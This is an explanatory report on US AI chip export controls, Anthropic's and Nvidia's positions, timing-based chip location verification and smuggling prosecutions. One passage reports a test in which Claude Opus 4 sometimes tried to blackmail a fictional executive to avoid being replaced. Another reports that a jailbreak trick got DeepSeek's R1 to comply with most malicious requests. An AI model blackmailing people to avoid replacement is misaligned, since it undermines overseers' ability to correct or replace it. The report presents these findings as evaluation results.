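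Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and arrive in 2026 or 2027. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, a mixture of H100s, H800s and H20s worth about $1 billion. He thought smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but could hardly hide $100 billion. So even if many chips got through, the controls could still keep China from getting the millions it would need.

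Amodei did not discuss renting chips in another country, a simpler way around the controls. By May 2026 Anthropic considered this a serious problem. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models on American chips in Southeast Asia. It also accuses Chinese developers of "distillation attacks", in which they use fake accounts to collect an American model's answers and train their own models on them.

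Anthropic's best evidence that the controls worked compares American and Chinese computing power. Its comment on the diffusion rule cites Epoch AI's estimate that the compute used for training had grown about fivefold a year among American developers since late 2021, and threefold in China. At those rates the gap would widen by a factor of 4.6 in three years. Anthropic's 2026 paper cites a forecast that Huawei's total output would have 4 per cent as much processing performance as Nvidia's that year and 2 per cent in 2027.

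The comparison of electricity use in the 2025 comment is less persuasive. Anthropic calculated that Huawei's 910C chip performs half as many operations per watt as Nvidia's GB200. That would be a serious handicap only in a country short of power, and China can power inefficient chips if it can make enough of them. Chhabra told the Senate that China had added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States.

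The quality of Chinese models is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's argument. Clark told Congress that DeepSeek's R1 models were about six months behind the American frontier when they came out in 2025. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated the American lead at "at least several months". If compute matters as much as Anthropic says and the compute gap was growing, the lead should have grown too. Anthropic says Chinese developers made up the difference through smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation. But developers may be able to stay close to the leaders with much less compute than Anthropic assumes. If Anthropic is right, closing the loopholes should leave Chinese models further behind, and if it is wrong, the gap should stay about the same.

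### Power and time for safety

Anthropic cares about compute because of what it thinks a government could do with very capable AI. In his 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that if China got millions of chips, both it and the United States would have powerful AI, and China might take the lead by directing more of its talent and industry to military uses. Without them, he wrote, only the United States and its allies would have powerful AI, at least for a while, and they might then keep their lead because AI can help build better AI. He said the aim was to prevent China from gaining military dominance, and that everyone should still benefit from AI in science and medicine.

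Anthropic's 2026 paper also argues that AI could watch and punish a dictator's opponents without the many people this has always required, some of whom may refuse. Amodei applies part of this worry to democracies too. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he proposes banning fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and warns that neither governments nor companies can safely have sole charge of the technology. But he thinks it matters a great deal that democracies get powerful AI first. He writes that a country three years behind could be like an army with medieval swords facing Marines from the Second World War.

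A separate argument, about safety, hardly appears in the January 2025 essay. Amodei made it in an interview with ChinaTalk the next month, saying that if the United States and China are closely matched, both will keep pushing ahead. In 2026 Anthropic argued more fully that if Chinese developers are close behind, American companies will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic thinks tighter controls and action against distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months, and that the United States would have more influence in talks with China about AI safety if it were well ahead.

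Anthropic supports this with evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. A US government centre found that a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Clark reported that in Anthropic's own tests, the same version refused 4 of 24 worrying questions about biological weapons, while two Claude models refused 12 and 13.

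These results give reason to worry about DeepSeek's models, but they do not show that American developers would use a longer lead to work on safety. Clark also described a test in which Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced, and said that models from every major developer behaved similarly. He told the committee that the United States could manage such risks at home but not in China. His argument supports keeping the most capable models under American control only if American companies do manage the risks.

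Anthropic's emphasis also changed with its audience. In its comment to Trump's Commerce Department, it mentioned biological weapons but argued mainly for American dominance, and predicted that the first country with powerful AI would gain "a decisive strategic advantage". A Chinese official who believed this would have good reason to speed up China's own AI development.

### Nvidia's dispute with Anthropic

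Nvidia attacked Anthropic over one sentence in the comment. Anthropic had written that smugglers hid processors in fake pregnancy bellies and packed Nvidia chips with live lobsters, to show how inventive they were. An Nvidia spokesperson told CNBC in May 2025 that American companies should innovate instead of telling "tall tales" about large, heavy and sensitive electronics being smuggled this way. The spokesperson added that America could not win at AI by manipulating regulators.

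Nvidia's objection to Anthropic's example of chips smuggled in a fake pregnancy belly had some merit. The article Anthropic cites in its footnote describes a woman carrying more than 200 Intel processors for ordinary computers, which are much smaller than an AI server and were not the target of the controls. Anthropic's example of a South Korean company that sent China 53,000 banned American chips is also weaker than it looks, because those chips were worth $12 million in total, or about $226 each, while an H100 costs tens of thousands of dollars.

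Nvidia's reply did not address the more serious cases in the same passage. Anthropic also cited a $390 million fraud case in Singapore involving servers with Nvidia chips, and reporting by The Information that several smuggling operations had handled deals worth more than $100 million. Smugglers on that scale can set up a company in a third country, order servers openly and send them on. Anthropic's use of memorable but weak examples let Nvidia mock the claim without answering it.

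The more important disagreement is over whether selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American technology. Chhabra told the Senate that the Chinese government wanted other countries to depend on China and would tolerate American chips only until it could replace them. He compared this to mobile networks, where he thought Western technology filled gaps in China's supply chain until Chinese companies were strong enough to compete abroad.

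In a 2026 paper, Anthropic answered Nvidia's claim that export bans help Huawei. In the worse of the paper's two scenarios, Chinese companies run their own services on American chips, which frees Chinese-made chips for data centres in poorer countries. American sales to China would then help Huawei sell more abroad. The paper also quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who said American chips made a "huge, really huge" difference and dismissed the worry that importing them would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency.

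This scenario requires Beijing to let in enough American chips to free Huawei's chips for export. In 2026 Beijing mostly refused the H200, which left more of China's demand to Chinese manufacturers. Anthropic was right that Beijing did not want to depend on Nvidia, but this reluctance also made the sales Anthropic had warned about much smaller.

### Are the developers protecting their own business?

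The tighter controls Anthropic supports would also help the company, which competes with Chinese developers and needs many chips itself. In a 2025 comment, Anthropic told the Commerce Department that supply was limiting the computing power available to American developers, and that there were not enough chips and electrical equipment to build data centres at home and abroad at the same time. The Decoder reports that critics accuse the company of stoking fears to limit competition.

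Anthropic does not seem to have lost much business to Chinese competitors so far. Amodei said in January 2026 that the company had almost never lost a corporate contract to a Chinese model, according to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026). He had an incentive to say this because it made his company look strong. But Anthropic warned in a 2026 paper that cheap, slightly weaker Chinese models could win much of the world market, so it may be more worried about future competition.

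The cloud companies' positions fit their interests closely. Microsoft and Google run data centres around the world and objected to a rule that limited where they could build them. Oracle, also a cloud company, strongly opposed that rule, yet Glueck wrote in February 2025 that American industry did not oppose greater export controls aimed at China. This was more or less true of the companies that rent out chips, but not of Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft then backed a bill that would have put American customers ahead of Chinese ones. According to investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia's China chip exports* (2025), they also liked its licence exemption for "trusted" companies. The bill therefore offered Microsoft the freedom abroad it had wanted in February.

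Microsoft's arguments may still be sincere, since a company can believe both that Poland should have American chips and that China should wait for them. But Microsoft did not have to give up anything for that belief, so its record is not evidence of how strongly the company holds it.

Google and Amazon have a further interest because they design their own AI chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, and rent them to developers such as Anthropic. If Nvidia lost its Chinese customers, it would have more chips to sell in America, where they compete with TPUs and Trainium. But Google and Amazon also buy Nvidia chips for their cloud businesses and would benefit from a larger supply. These conflicting interests may explain why Amazon supported the GAIN AI Act only in private and Google took no position.

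Supporting the diffusion rule was easy for Anthropic, which rented most of its computing power and had little to lose from limits on foreign data centres. OpenAI's proposals were more of a compromise. Abolishing the national caps would have made it easier for the company to expand abroad, but hardware safeguards could have added cost and delay for data centres in the riskier countries.

Anthropic gave up some business in September 2025, when it stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by entities in China or other restricted countries. Until then, Chinese companies could use Claude through foreign subsidiaries. Chhabra testified that Anthropic had put national security ahead of its "near-term profit interest", and knew of no other frontier developer with such a policy. The long-term effect on Anthropic's business is less clear, because the ban also made it harder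 for Chinese competitors to learn from Claude. Chhabra also asked the government to consider similar restrictions for the whole industry, which would have stopped Anthropic's American competitors from taking the customers it had turned away.

Anthropic's relationship with Nvidia is a better test of whether money affects a developer's views. In November 2025 Nvidia announced that it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which also uses its chips, so Anthropic had two good reasons to stop criticising Nvidia's sales to China. Two weeks later Chhabra told the Senate that the H200 should not be sold there, and in January Amodei made his comparison with North Korea. Anthropic was less vulnerable than some developers because it could also rent Google's and Amazon's chips, but keeping quiet would still have been safer. Nvidia has also invested in OpenAI, but OpenAI's proposals cannot show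 whether the money affected its views. They date from March 2025, before Nvidia announced its largest investment plan for the company that September.

Amodei has also asked for rules that would restrict Anthropic itself. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he proposed that outside experts test every model above a certain level of compute for four dangers, including help with biological weapons and loss of human control, and that the government be able to block a model's release. Large companies can usually afford such tests more easily than small ones, so the proposal might still give Anthropic an advantage over new competitors. But the government could also stop Anthropic from selling its best model, so the proposal is hard to explain if the company's only aim is to protect its business.

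## How a chip's location can be verified

OpenAI suggested that buyers in riskier countries could have advanced chips if hardware safeguards prevented diversion, but did not say how the safeguards would work. To check a chip's location, most researchers favour having a computer at a known place send the chip a message and time the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near that computer. The method is too coarse to identify a particular building, but it can show that a chip is not in China.

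### Why GPS and internet addresses are weaker

Satellite positioning systems such as GPS can be accurate to about three metres, far more accurate than timing. But the signals are faint and often do not get through the walls of a data centre. Ordinary GPS signals are also unencrypted, so anyone with a suitable transmitter can imitate them. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 comparison of the options by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a GPS attack that cost researchers about $200, and another in which researchers steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments registering the change.

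In October 2021, a year before the first general export rule on AI chips, Nvidia applied for a patent on a device that combines a positioning circuit with a cryptographic processor. *Remote attestation of device location* (Ramakrishnan, 2024) describes how such a device could provide evidence of its location. A digital signature can prove which device sent a set of coordinates, but if the satellite signal was fake, the device will sign the wrong coordinates.

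Internet addresses are even easier to disguise. Databases link each address to a rough location, but a user can send traffic through a computer in another country and appear to be there. *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads* (Krishnan, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by engineers from companies including Intel and Oracle, calls this kind of location check easy to fool. Gambling and film-streaming sites, which have to keep out customers from certain places, have had the same problem for years. *CPV* (Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot) proposed timing as a remedy for such sites well before anyone applied it to AI chips.

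### How the timing works

The method needs a landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, and a secret key inside the chip. Modern AI chips already have such keys. A check goes like this:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. This is attestation, the chip's proof of its identity.
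3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives.
4. The server checks the signature against its records, which confirms which chip replied.
5. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The number has to be random, because otherwise the owner could record the chip's answer, ship the chip to China and leave an ordinary computer behind to replay the recording. The server does all the timing, so nobody has to trust the chip's own clock.

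Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in empty space. The signal has to go there and back, so only half the time counts:

greatest distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Each millisecond of response time therefore adds 100 kilometres to the calculated distance. This distance is an upper limit, and the chip is usually much closer, because busy networks, indirect cable routes and the time the chip needs to sign the challenge all delay the reply.

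### A landmark in Singapore

Suppose a company has declared that its H100s are in Malaysia, and the nearest landmark server is in Singapore. One of the chips replies in 3 milliseconds. The greatest possible distance is:

200 × 3 ÷ 2 = 300 km

Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. The chip replied sooner, so it is not in Shenzhen. It may not be in Malaysia, though, because Singapore and part of Indonesia are also within the circle of 300 kilometres around Singapore. If a more precise location is needed, other landmarks can time the same chip, which must be in the area where all the circles overlap.

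If the reply instead takes 30 milliseconds, the limit becomes 3,000 kilometres, and the circle includes both Malaysia and Shenzhen. The measurement cannot show whether the chip has been smuggled or is in the right data centre behind a slow connection. Someone hiding a chip can add delay, but this only makes the circle larger and cannot make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be near Singapore.

One quick reply is enough to clear a chip, even after many slow ones, so the server can repeat the test and keep only the fastest time. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an undated proposal with the same title as IAPS's report, suggests testing a chip about 20 times in a row and flagging it only if its replies stay suspicious for hours or days.

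### How accurate it is on real networks

IAPS used real network timings to test a similar case in Japan. A signal from a data centre in Tokyo took 4.665 milliseconds to reach Osaka one way, which puts the chip within 933 kilometres of Osaka and rules out China. A signal from Shanghai took 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a limit of 4,848 kilometres. The actual distances are about 400 and 1,400 kilometres, so the limits were two to three and a half times too large, but they were still enough to distinguish the honest case (Tokyo) from the suspicious one (Shanghai).

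Data rarely takes the shortest route, so its travel time is not always a good measure of distance. IAPS found that messages between Seoul and Shanghai took about as long as messages between Seoul and Bratislava, which is nine times as far away. An honest owner with a connection like that would keep failing the test unless a landmark was nearby.

The formula's speed of 200 kilometres per millisecond is also a compromise, because radio and laser signals travel through air or space at nearly 300. A cautious regulator could use 300, which would raise the maximum distance implied by the Malaysian chip's quick reply from 300 to 450 kilometres and still rule out Shenzhen. But the larger circles would also leave more chips under suspicion even though they are where their owners say they are. After some experiments with real timings, IAPS thought this might happen in more than half of cases.

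Accuracy depends mostly on how close the nearest landmark is. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) tested this on rented GPUs, using public measuring stations as landmarks. In one run, 30 stations returned timings, and the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 kilometres. For a GPU that was supposed to be in Sofia, the test could not rule out Reykjavik. The results were much better for a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The nearest of 168 stations with usable timings replied in 0.79 milliseconds, and together the stations placed the chip within 44 kilometres of its declared data centre. An older V100 had no usable station that close, and the limit was 270 kilometres.

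These tests are good evidence about the timing but not the whole method. The stations timed replies from the computer that housed the GPU, not signed replies from the GPU itself, and no one was trying to deceive them. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) was designed to work even if some participants are dishonest, and it located computers to within 100 kilometres over much of the area tested.

An error of 100 kilometres is too small to confuse Singapore with Shenzhen, but it could make a chip in the Russian territory of Kaliningrad appear to be in Gdansk, Poland, about 100 kilometres away. A landmark in Gdansk would have to receive a chip's reply in less than a millisecond to show that the chip is in the city.

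### The H100 prototype and the cost

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that developers have built a rough version of the system for Nvidia's H100. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* adds that the prototype's landmarks ran on Google's ordinary cloud service. The prototype shows that a chip already on sale can work with the system without new hardware, and that the system's operator can rent the landmarks. It is weak evidence that the system would work across millions of chips or against owners who want to cheat. Even so, it makes the trade associations' argument that the technology is not ready a weaker reason to do nothing.

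Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware, the built-in software that runs the chip, would cost under $1 million and that the landmarks would cost another $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. According to Transformer, that annual amount would pay for 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each.

IAPS's own 2024 estimate was much lower, at under $1 million to set up the whole system and run it for several years. It assumed a few dozen landmarks, each costing at most $3,000 to install and $6,500 a year to run. At those maximum prices, the total for 50 landmarks would pass $1 million in the third year. The two estimates differ mainly in the number of landmarks and the price of running each one. A few dozen landmarks may be enough to show that chips are outside China, since a handful could cover all of Western Europe or South America. Locating chips more precisely takes more landmarks.

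Even the highest figure is tiny for Nvidia, which spends $12.5 million on research and development about every four hours. But the estimates cover only the technology, and a suspicious reading is useful only if someone investigates it. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is already short of money for enforcement.

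Estimates of how long the work would take vary. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate of as little as six months, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives two to four years. The longer estimate comes from a review of ways to enforce treaties, which governments might try to evade. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the software version as feasible soon but says that strong tamper protection needs more research.

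### When the check does not help

A chip can reply to a location check only after someone installs it and connects it to a network, but smugglers often divert chips on the way to the customer. US authorities have hidden tracking devices in some shipments to cover this gap. According to I-Connect007, people involved in diversion said they search for these devices.

Some data centres keep their machines off the internet for security, so a chip that fails to respond to a location check has not necessarily been smuggled. A missing response can still be useful evidence if a register records who owns each chip and where it should be. If 100 of a company's 10,000 chips don't respond, they may be broken or in storage, but if none of the 10,000 respond, BIS has a good reason to visit.

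The method also depends on the chip's key staying secret. Nvidia puts the key on the chip itself, which makes it hard to extract, but *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) points out that Nvidia did not design this protection to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. Anyone who copied a key could have another machine answer in the chip's place. An attacker who took control of a landmark could make it report false times, but a system with many landmarks can tolerate a few false reports.

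Even a perfect location check would miss Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. If a chip in Malaysia trains a model for a company in Beijing, the chip is still where its owner says it is. BIS tried to deal with such rentals separately in its November 2026 rule on remote access.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the timing method's effectiveness as "high", meaning that even well-resourced buyers with links to a government would find it difficult to evade. That rating seems generous, because IAPS expected sophisticated and motivated opponents to get around the method, and Avellar and Grunewald say their ratings are judgements rather than test results. IAPS made a more modest case for the method, comparing it to a spam filter, which is worth having because it stops most careless attempts. Most smugglers are traders trying to make money, so extra cost and a higher risk of getting caught would probably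 deter some of them.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a planned test that may provide better evidence. Lucid sells verification technology, but a government-funded institute would design the attacks without showing Lucid the plan, and would publish any failures. One aim is to find out whether the system detects that someone has moved a GPU.

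### Recognising a chip without its key

Tee and Happel propose replacing the secret key with a physical fingerprint, because no two chips are manufactured exactly alike, even if they are the same model. Their program makes the processing units inside a GPU race to add one to a shared counter and records the number each unit reads. Small physical differences affect the order in which the units reach the counter, so the pattern of results identifies the chip.

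The landmark server would send a random number with each request, as in the ordinary method. The number determines which parts of the chip take part in the race and how long they wait, so every number produces a different fingerprint and an old answer can't be reused. The manufacturer would have to record each chip's fingerprints for many numbers before selling it.

Tee and Happel tested the idea on 24 rented H200s. They ran the program ten times on each chip for each of two random numbers, 480 runs in all. They kept eight runs from each set of ten as a reference and tried to identify the chip from the other two. They identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time from a single run, and every time when they used both runs and took the closer match.

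The result is promising for such a small test, but a real system would have to recognise one chip among hundreds of thousands, many with similar fingerprints. Tee and Happel also say it is not yet known whether the fingerprint survives transport, temperature changes and years of use. They have not ruled out that an attacker could imitate a chip by simulating it.

The fingerprint also makes the signal harder to time. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, roughly a thousand times as long as the reply from Malaysia, and the server would have to subtract the running time to get the signal's travel time. If the running time varied by 1 per cent, or 29 milliseconds, the distance would be uncertain by 2,900 kilometres, more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. An owner who found a way to run the program slightly faster could use the time saved to hide that the chip had moved.

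Alpay and Alpay also tried fingerprinting GPUs by how long their different parts take to read memory. They could always distinguish an RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000. But these are different products, so the result does not show that the method can distinguish two chips of the same model, which a smuggler would be most likely to swap.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has built its own location check into Fleet Intelligence, a service that helps data-centre operators keep track of large numbers of GPUs. The company confirmed in December 2025 that it had developed the software, which measures how long a chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. The time taken gives a rough idea of which country the chip is in, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*.

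*Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, from PC Guide, reports that location is only a small part of what the service monitors, which also includes how heavily customers use their GPUs, how they have configured them and what errors occur. PC Guide says the service's location estimates are about as accurate as those from internet addresses. They should be harder to fake, because a signal cannot arrive sooner than physics allows. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech* reports that Nvidia planned to start with its Blackwell chips, which have better attestation than older models, and said it was looking at options for earlier chips.

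Customers install Nvidia's software themselves. It was optional when Nvidia announced it, but in 2026 the company made it compulsory for some customers. A voluntary check can help an honest company prove that it still has its chips, but it does little to catch smugglers, who will not install the software. As long as honest customers can also decline, BIS cannot treat a missing report as a warning sign.

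Nvidia controls the servers. Because it already has its customers' trust and technical data, the service is cheap to run. But Nvidia earns money from every chip it sells, including those that end up in China, so a government relying on Fleet Intelligence would probably want an independent check of the results.

### Inspections, video checks and random returns

BIS can also send an inspector to the data centre to compare the serial numbers on a sample of chips with the export records and check that the machines work. Avellar and Grunewald rate inspections as highly effective but recommend saving them for risky exports, because they take so much time and money. Inspectors can be fooled. In 2026, US prosecutors accused three men connected with the server company Super Micro of replacing smuggled servers with dummies that carried copied serial-number stickers. One allegedly posed as an assistant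 from a local law firm during the inspection.

Verifying a chip's location by video is cheaper. BIS could have companies install fixed cameras, much as nuclear inspectors do, or an auditor could direct an employee with a camera around the building. AI can now generate convincing live video of a data centre that does not exist, so the auditor would ask the employee to do unpredictable things, such as open a certain rack or hold up a code.

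Avellar and Grunewald also suggest random return requests, which nobody yet uses for export controls. BIS would pick some serial numbers and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or other office. An owner whose chips were in Shenzhen would struggle to get them back in time.

A small sample can catch a large diversion. If a company had secretly sold 10 per cent of its chips, a request for 30 chips chosen at random would include at least one missing chip about 96 per cent of the time, compared with about a quarter of the time if it had sold only 1 per cent.

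Avellar and Grunewald think that returning chips would add little to the work of replacing broken ones. Staff at one US supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45 per cent of their A100s and H100s each year, a rate equivalent to 45 chips in a data centre with 10,000. Returning another 30 would add more work than they suggest, but a data centre of that size could probably manage it. Preparing embassies to receive the chips, store them safely and recognise fakes would be harder.

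Avellar and Grunewald compare the methods as follows, with the main weakness of each added in the last column:

| Method | Effectiveness | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking export documents | Low | Not invasive | Forged papers |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Cost, dummy servers |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for installation | Faked video |
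| Directed video tour | Medium | Relatively invasive | Faked video |
| Random returns | High | Relatively invasive | Swapped serial numbers |
| Timing replies | High | Not invasive | Chips that are offline, stolen keys |

Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another option, in which machines sold together keep checking that they are near each other. This would catch someone who sold a few servers out of a large cluster, but not someone who moved the whole cluster.

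Timing is the only one of these methods that could check a very large number of chips every day, so it makes sense as a first filter. BIS could then send its few inspectors to places where chips had stopped responding or kept responding slowly. For data centres that stay off the internet, BIS would have to rely entirely on inspections or returns. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would have accepted audits and certain company certifications as alternatives to timing.

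### Why a location check is not a kill switch

A location check shows that a certain chip is within a certain distance of a certain server. It does not disable the chip, as a kill switch would, so a chip that failed every check would keep working normally unless someone had added a separate mechanism to stop it. The check also does not reveal what the chip is computing, because the chip's reply contains only a signed random number.

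Nvidia's critics and customers have often discussed location tracking and remote shutdown together. TechInformed reports that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over the possibility that its H20 chips contained both functions, and that Nvidia denied the chips had any backdoors. Nvidia also said that its chips contain no kill switches, according to Transformer, which points out that verifying a chip's location by timing its replies does not require one. Fudzilla's *Nvidia cooks up chip-tracking tech* (2025) reports that Nvidia's own location check grew out of a tool for monitoring the performance of data-centre processors.

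The suspicion has some basis, because researchers have proposed combining location verification with ways to slow or disable chips. IAPS discussed "region locking", in which a chip would slow down or stop if it could not prove that it was in a permitted place, much as some printers reject ink cartridges from other regions. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats location verification separately from offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it holds a valid licence. But it also mentions that reliable location data could make it possible to deactivate smuggled chips.

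Supporters of location checks sometimes overstate the protection against kill switches. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, by an advocacy group that backs the bill, says the bill explicitly forbids them. The sentence it quotes says only that nobody may interpret the bill as requiring kill switches, which would leave a company free to add one. A foreign buyer would also have to trust that a later firmware update would not add other functions to the location check. Publishing the code and letting owners decide when to install updates would help, but a buyer who distrusts the US government may still prefer a chip with no location check.

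## Chip smuggling and the Chip Security Act

In May 2025 Jensen Huang told reporters there was no evidence that anyone was diverting Nvidia's AI chips. The same month, members of both parties in Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced AI chips to have location verification before export. US prosecutors have since brought several large smuggling cases, and a House committee has approved the bill with no votes against it. The chip industry still opposes the bill, arguing that the checks may not work and could drive foreign customers away.

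### How many chips reach China illegally

The main estimate of chip smuggling to China comes from a working paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) reports that smugglers may have taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Grunewald and Fist combined public evidence with a probabilistic model, which gives each unknown quantity a range of plausible values and calculates the possible totals. The median is a rough guide at best because the top of the range is at least 20 times the bottom.

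In October 2023, CNAS (2023) had guessed that only hundreds of controlled chips, or possibly a few thousand, would reach China that year. It thought independent traders did most of the smuggling and expected larger, better organised operations to follow. Some of the increase between the two figures is probably real, but part may only reflect better evidence.

Transformer reports that the Financial Times found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months of 2025, after a brief stop in Southeast Asian ports. At $30,000 each, that would be about 33,000 chips, or 133,000 a year, which is very close to the CNAS median. The match is partly luck, because smugglers charge a markup and often sell whole servers. At $50,000 a chip, the same money would have bought only 20,000 chips. The two figures also cover different years.

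Nvidia legally sold about a million chips in China in 2024, but these were much weaker than the H100. If the smuggled chips were all H100s, 140,000 of them, the top of the range, would have had a combined TPP of about 2.2 billion, against 2.4 billion for a million H20s. Smuggling on that scale would have nearly doubled the training power that China got from Nvidia that year. At the bottom of the range, 10,000 H100s would have added about 7 per cent.

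CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) also gives reasons to expect a lot of smuggling. China has a long history of obtaining restricted American technology, rarely with any criminal or civil penalty, and the banned chips are faster, more plentiful and easier to program than those it can buy legally. These are good reasons to think that smuggling happens, but they don't help much in estimating how many chips are smuggled.

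Grunewald told Transformer that smuggling usually starts when a shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country legally imports the chips. Someone then relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. A shipment can be a handful of chips or 10,000 that go straight into a data centre.

### The criminal cases

In early 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud in the $390 million server case that Anthropic later cited to the Commerce Department. The authorities reportedly had evidence that the chips were going to DeepSeek.

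On December 8, 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to send China at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Trump announced the same day that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers.

The largest American case began in March 2026, when prosecutors indicted three men connected with the server company Super Micro. They accused one of the men, a co-founder, of diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The men allegedly used hair dryers to remove and attach labels when preparing the dummy servers that inspectors saw, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *Pass the Chip Security Act*.

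On March 25 the Justice Department announced another case, accusing two Americans and a Chinese national of plotting to send China what the Washington Examiner describes as 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million. That is about $283,000 each, far too much for one chip but about right for an eight-chip server, so the plot probably involved several thousand chips.

In April CyberScoop counted six men charged within three weeks with smuggling "billions of dollars' worth" of AI chips. If these are the defendants in the two March cases, the Super Micro case accounts for nearly all of that value. Two billion dollars would buy about 50,000 chips at $40,000 each, several times the low end of the CNAS range for all chips smuggled in 2024, though the scheme may have lasted more than a year. The indictments are only accusations, and they are little help in estimating total smuggling because they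 cover only people who were caught.

### Nvidia's changing answer

Huang said on a trip to Taiwan in May 2025 that "there's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* described the Chip Security Act as Congress telling him to prove it.

Huang was wrong even then. The New York Times had found vendors openly selling H100s at a market in Shenzhen, and Singapore had already charged the three men. Press reports and charges are evidence of large-scale smuggling, though a company can fairly say they do not prove it.

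By October 2026 Nvidia no longer denied that diversion happened. When MIT Technology Review asked whether Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software could help prevent smuggling, the company did not answer directly, but said that governments and the media had found "insignificant diversion", which it called "a drop in the bucket" beside the "ocean of domestic compute China already has". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports the exchange.

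Calling smuggling "a drop in the bucket" makes most sense when it is compared with Nvidia's sales. One billion dollars of smuggled chips in three months was about 2 per cent of the company's revenue at the time, but a much bigger share of China's chip supply. If the CNAS median is right, smugglers brought in about 70 chips for every 100 Ascend 910Bs that Huawei reportedly made in 2024, and the smuggled chips were probably better. For China, the phrase seems fair only near the bottom of the CNAS range.

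### What the Chip Security Act would require

Republican senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate version, S. 1705, in May 2025. Four Republicans and four Democrats introduced a House version, H.R. 3447, on May 15, as Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, sponsored it, and the other seven included Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who has designed computer chips.

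The U.S. House of Representatives' original *Chip Security Act* (2025) covers the categories of chips and computers that BIS already uses for its AI controls, along with any similar categories that replace them. It does not set its own performance limits. It therefore covers the H100 and H200, but the H20 seems to fall just outside. This version has no exemption for powerful gaming chips.

Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require location verification on every covered chip before anyone exported it, re-exported it from one foreign country to another, or transferred it within a foreign country. A chip already in Malaysia would need verification if its owner sold it to another Malaysian company, but not if the owner kept it. The bill requires the techniques to be "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law, but does not name a method.

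Companies with an export licence or other authorisation would also have to tell BIS promptly if they received credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. At present, Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what a reseller does with their chips unless they know that it plans to divert them, as Avellar and Grunewald explain. BIS guidance says that a company must ask questions when it sees warning signs and cannot protect itself by avoiding information. But a seller that never learns where its chips went has little to ask about. With location checks, the seller would know where they were, and it would have to report credible evidence of diversion to BIS.

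The reporting duty might have missed sales to Malaysia and Singapore, the countries that smugglers used most. It applied only to companies with an authorisation, and for most of the time that Congress was considering the bill, exporters did not in practice need a licence to send H100s to either country.

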